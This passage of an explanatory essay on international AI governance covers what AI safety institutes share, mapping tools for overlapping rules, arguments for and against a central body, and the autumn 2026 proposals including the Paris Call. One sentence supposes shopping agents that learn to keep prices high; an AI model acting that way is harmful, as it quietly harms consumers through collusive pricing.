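| Share by default | Standards for testing and for managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts, detailed testing methods, test results once a model is on sale |
| Do not share with the network for now | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, company secrets such as model weights |

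Sharing definitions and tests among the institutes is easy to defend. Companies would face fewer conflicting demands, and smaller institutes would not have to build everything themselves. Developers might also have less reason to move to whichever country had the weakest standards.

The information in the last row is what other governments would most like to have before a dangerous model reaches their citizens. Thurnherr would withhold it because the British and American institutes depend on the companies' goodwill. If an institute let secrets leak, companies might stop cooperating, and then nobody in government would see the results. This is a good reason while cooperation is voluntary, but Thurnherr notes that it would weaken if the institutes could compel companies to provide information. Sharing detailed methods is a more lasting problem, because an evaluator has to find ways of drawing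 out a model's dangerous abilities, and a criminal could use the same methods.

Thurnherr also warns that institutes could share too much of their thinking. If they all adopted one research programme to avoid duplicating work, they might all miss the same danger, much as three panels reading the same studies would. They could reduce this risk by using the same format for results while designing some of their own tests.

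### Keeping a map of who does what

Governments could instead leave the bodies as they are and keep better track of them. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion of this idea for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The participants considered a draft report that offers three tools. A "stack" arranges laws, standards and other documents by how abstract they are. It grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. A "map" sorts the documents by theme, such as safety or transparency. The third tool identifies "anchors", the documents that others build on, and "hooks", which connect those other documents to the anchors.

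According to the draft report, different rules can work together without becoming identical. For instance, a map of the rules could show a company that following one country's standard already satisfies most of another's. This would help small organisations most, since they have the fewest staff to read overlapping rules. Participants worried that full harmonisation would pull everyone down to the weakest standard all could accept. They also wanted the map kept up to date, because rules can change in a week and institutions' roles can change too.

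These tools would be better at revealing conflicts and overlaps between rules than at revealing hazards that no rule covers. A map could list dozens of documents under "safety" even if none dealt with shopping agents that learn to keep prices high. To find that gap, someone would have to compare the documents with a list of risks, as the researchers at MIT have done. Tanner and colleagues had argued for a network of separate institutions in an earlier report, so they had reason to like a tool that makes such a network easier to manage.

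Singapore has a more practical form of coordination. Its government matches companies that use AI with independent testers who can examine a specific concern, such as discrimination in hiring. Demand was strong enough that the government added an accreditation scheme for testers. The matching can help with harms that depend on how a customer uses a model, which the developer may never see. But a company has to know what it is worried about before it can ask for the right tester.

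### Would a central body do better?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, studied the case for a single international organisation by looking at trade, the environment and other fields. They found two clear advantages. A central body has more influence over governments, and taking part in one costs less than attending dozens of separate meetings. That saving matters most to poor countries and campaign groups.

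Their best example of the harm from separate bodies is the ozone treaty. From 1987 it encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Other agreements covered climate change, and governments took almost thirty years to amend the ozone treaty to deal with the problem. As with the GM crops and their weedkillers in Britain, people had judged each part under its own rules.

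The main argument against a central body is that it would be slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Larger groups also take longer to agree. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, whereas in the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 per cent cut. AI talks could be especially slow because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest and know far more about the technology.

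Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central institution could be a single point of failure. If it makes a mistake or cannot adapt, there may be no rival to correct it, and its existence may discourage others from creating a better one. They think a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

Industry could capture a central body more easily, since it would have to lobby only one institution. Cihon and colleagues mention complaints of undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But separate bodies are also vulnerable, because a rich company can send people to every meeting and a small charity cannot. Powerful countries can also move an argument to whichever organisation suits them, as rich countries did when they moved intellectual property out of one United Nations body and eventually into the World Trade Organization. Weaker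 groups sometimes benefit from the same tactic. Campaigners against landmines got their ban by leaving a stalled forum and starting a new one.

Cihon and colleagues were writing about making rules as well as gathering evidence, so some of their objections apply less to a body that only assesses. Scientists can compare studies before countries agree on tariffs or limits. A central assessor would also be less of a single point of failure if other bodies kept the right to make their own assessments, as the National Academy of Sciences' panel wanted in 1969. Capture would still be a danger, because an industry that influenced the assessor's list of priorities could keep its own hazards off it.

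In 2020 Cihon and colleagues recommended watching the existing bodies before deciding, to see whether they contradicted one another, worked together, and filled gaps without being told to. The network of AI institutes has since made progress on working together by running joint tests. Examples of the institutes filling gaps unprompted are harder to find.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The next large declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, was weaker on testing. Governments and companies agreed to it on 9 November at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron.

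Signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) promise to develop a common framework for testing models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, build a public collection of tests and findings, and share warnings about serious incidents. Governments are also to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might have helped the researchers who knew about the gene-edited babies.

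The promises become vaguer where they would burden companies most. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. The common framework would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which the institutes and companies already study. It could make their results easier to compare, but it would do little for neglected subjects such as employment.

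Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an agreement can attract more participants by demanding less of them. The Paris Call fits this pattern, since its organisers gained the companies' signatures but testing remained largely voluntary.

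Amodei proposed stricter rules in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require the leading AI companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could also block risky training. The plan would address the problem of access, because companies could no longer refuse to let evaluators in. It would help less with hazards that no evaluator was assigned to examine, unless the law also specified which subjects the tests must cover.

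David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December 2026 report by Axios. Established companies can sometimes afford rules that would ruin a smaller rival, so suspicion is reasonable when one asks for regulation. But that does not show that outside testing is a bad idea. Lawmakers could limit the rules to the most capable models, pay the evaluators from public funds and let someone other than the companies choose them.

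UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the most ambitious timetable. On 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN has shown that it can set up an advisory body that quickly, since its scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report within a year of its creation. A framework that gave inspectors access to companies' models would be much harder to finish in a year, because the countries where those companies are based would have to agree, and neither the United States nor China had signed even the Paris Call.
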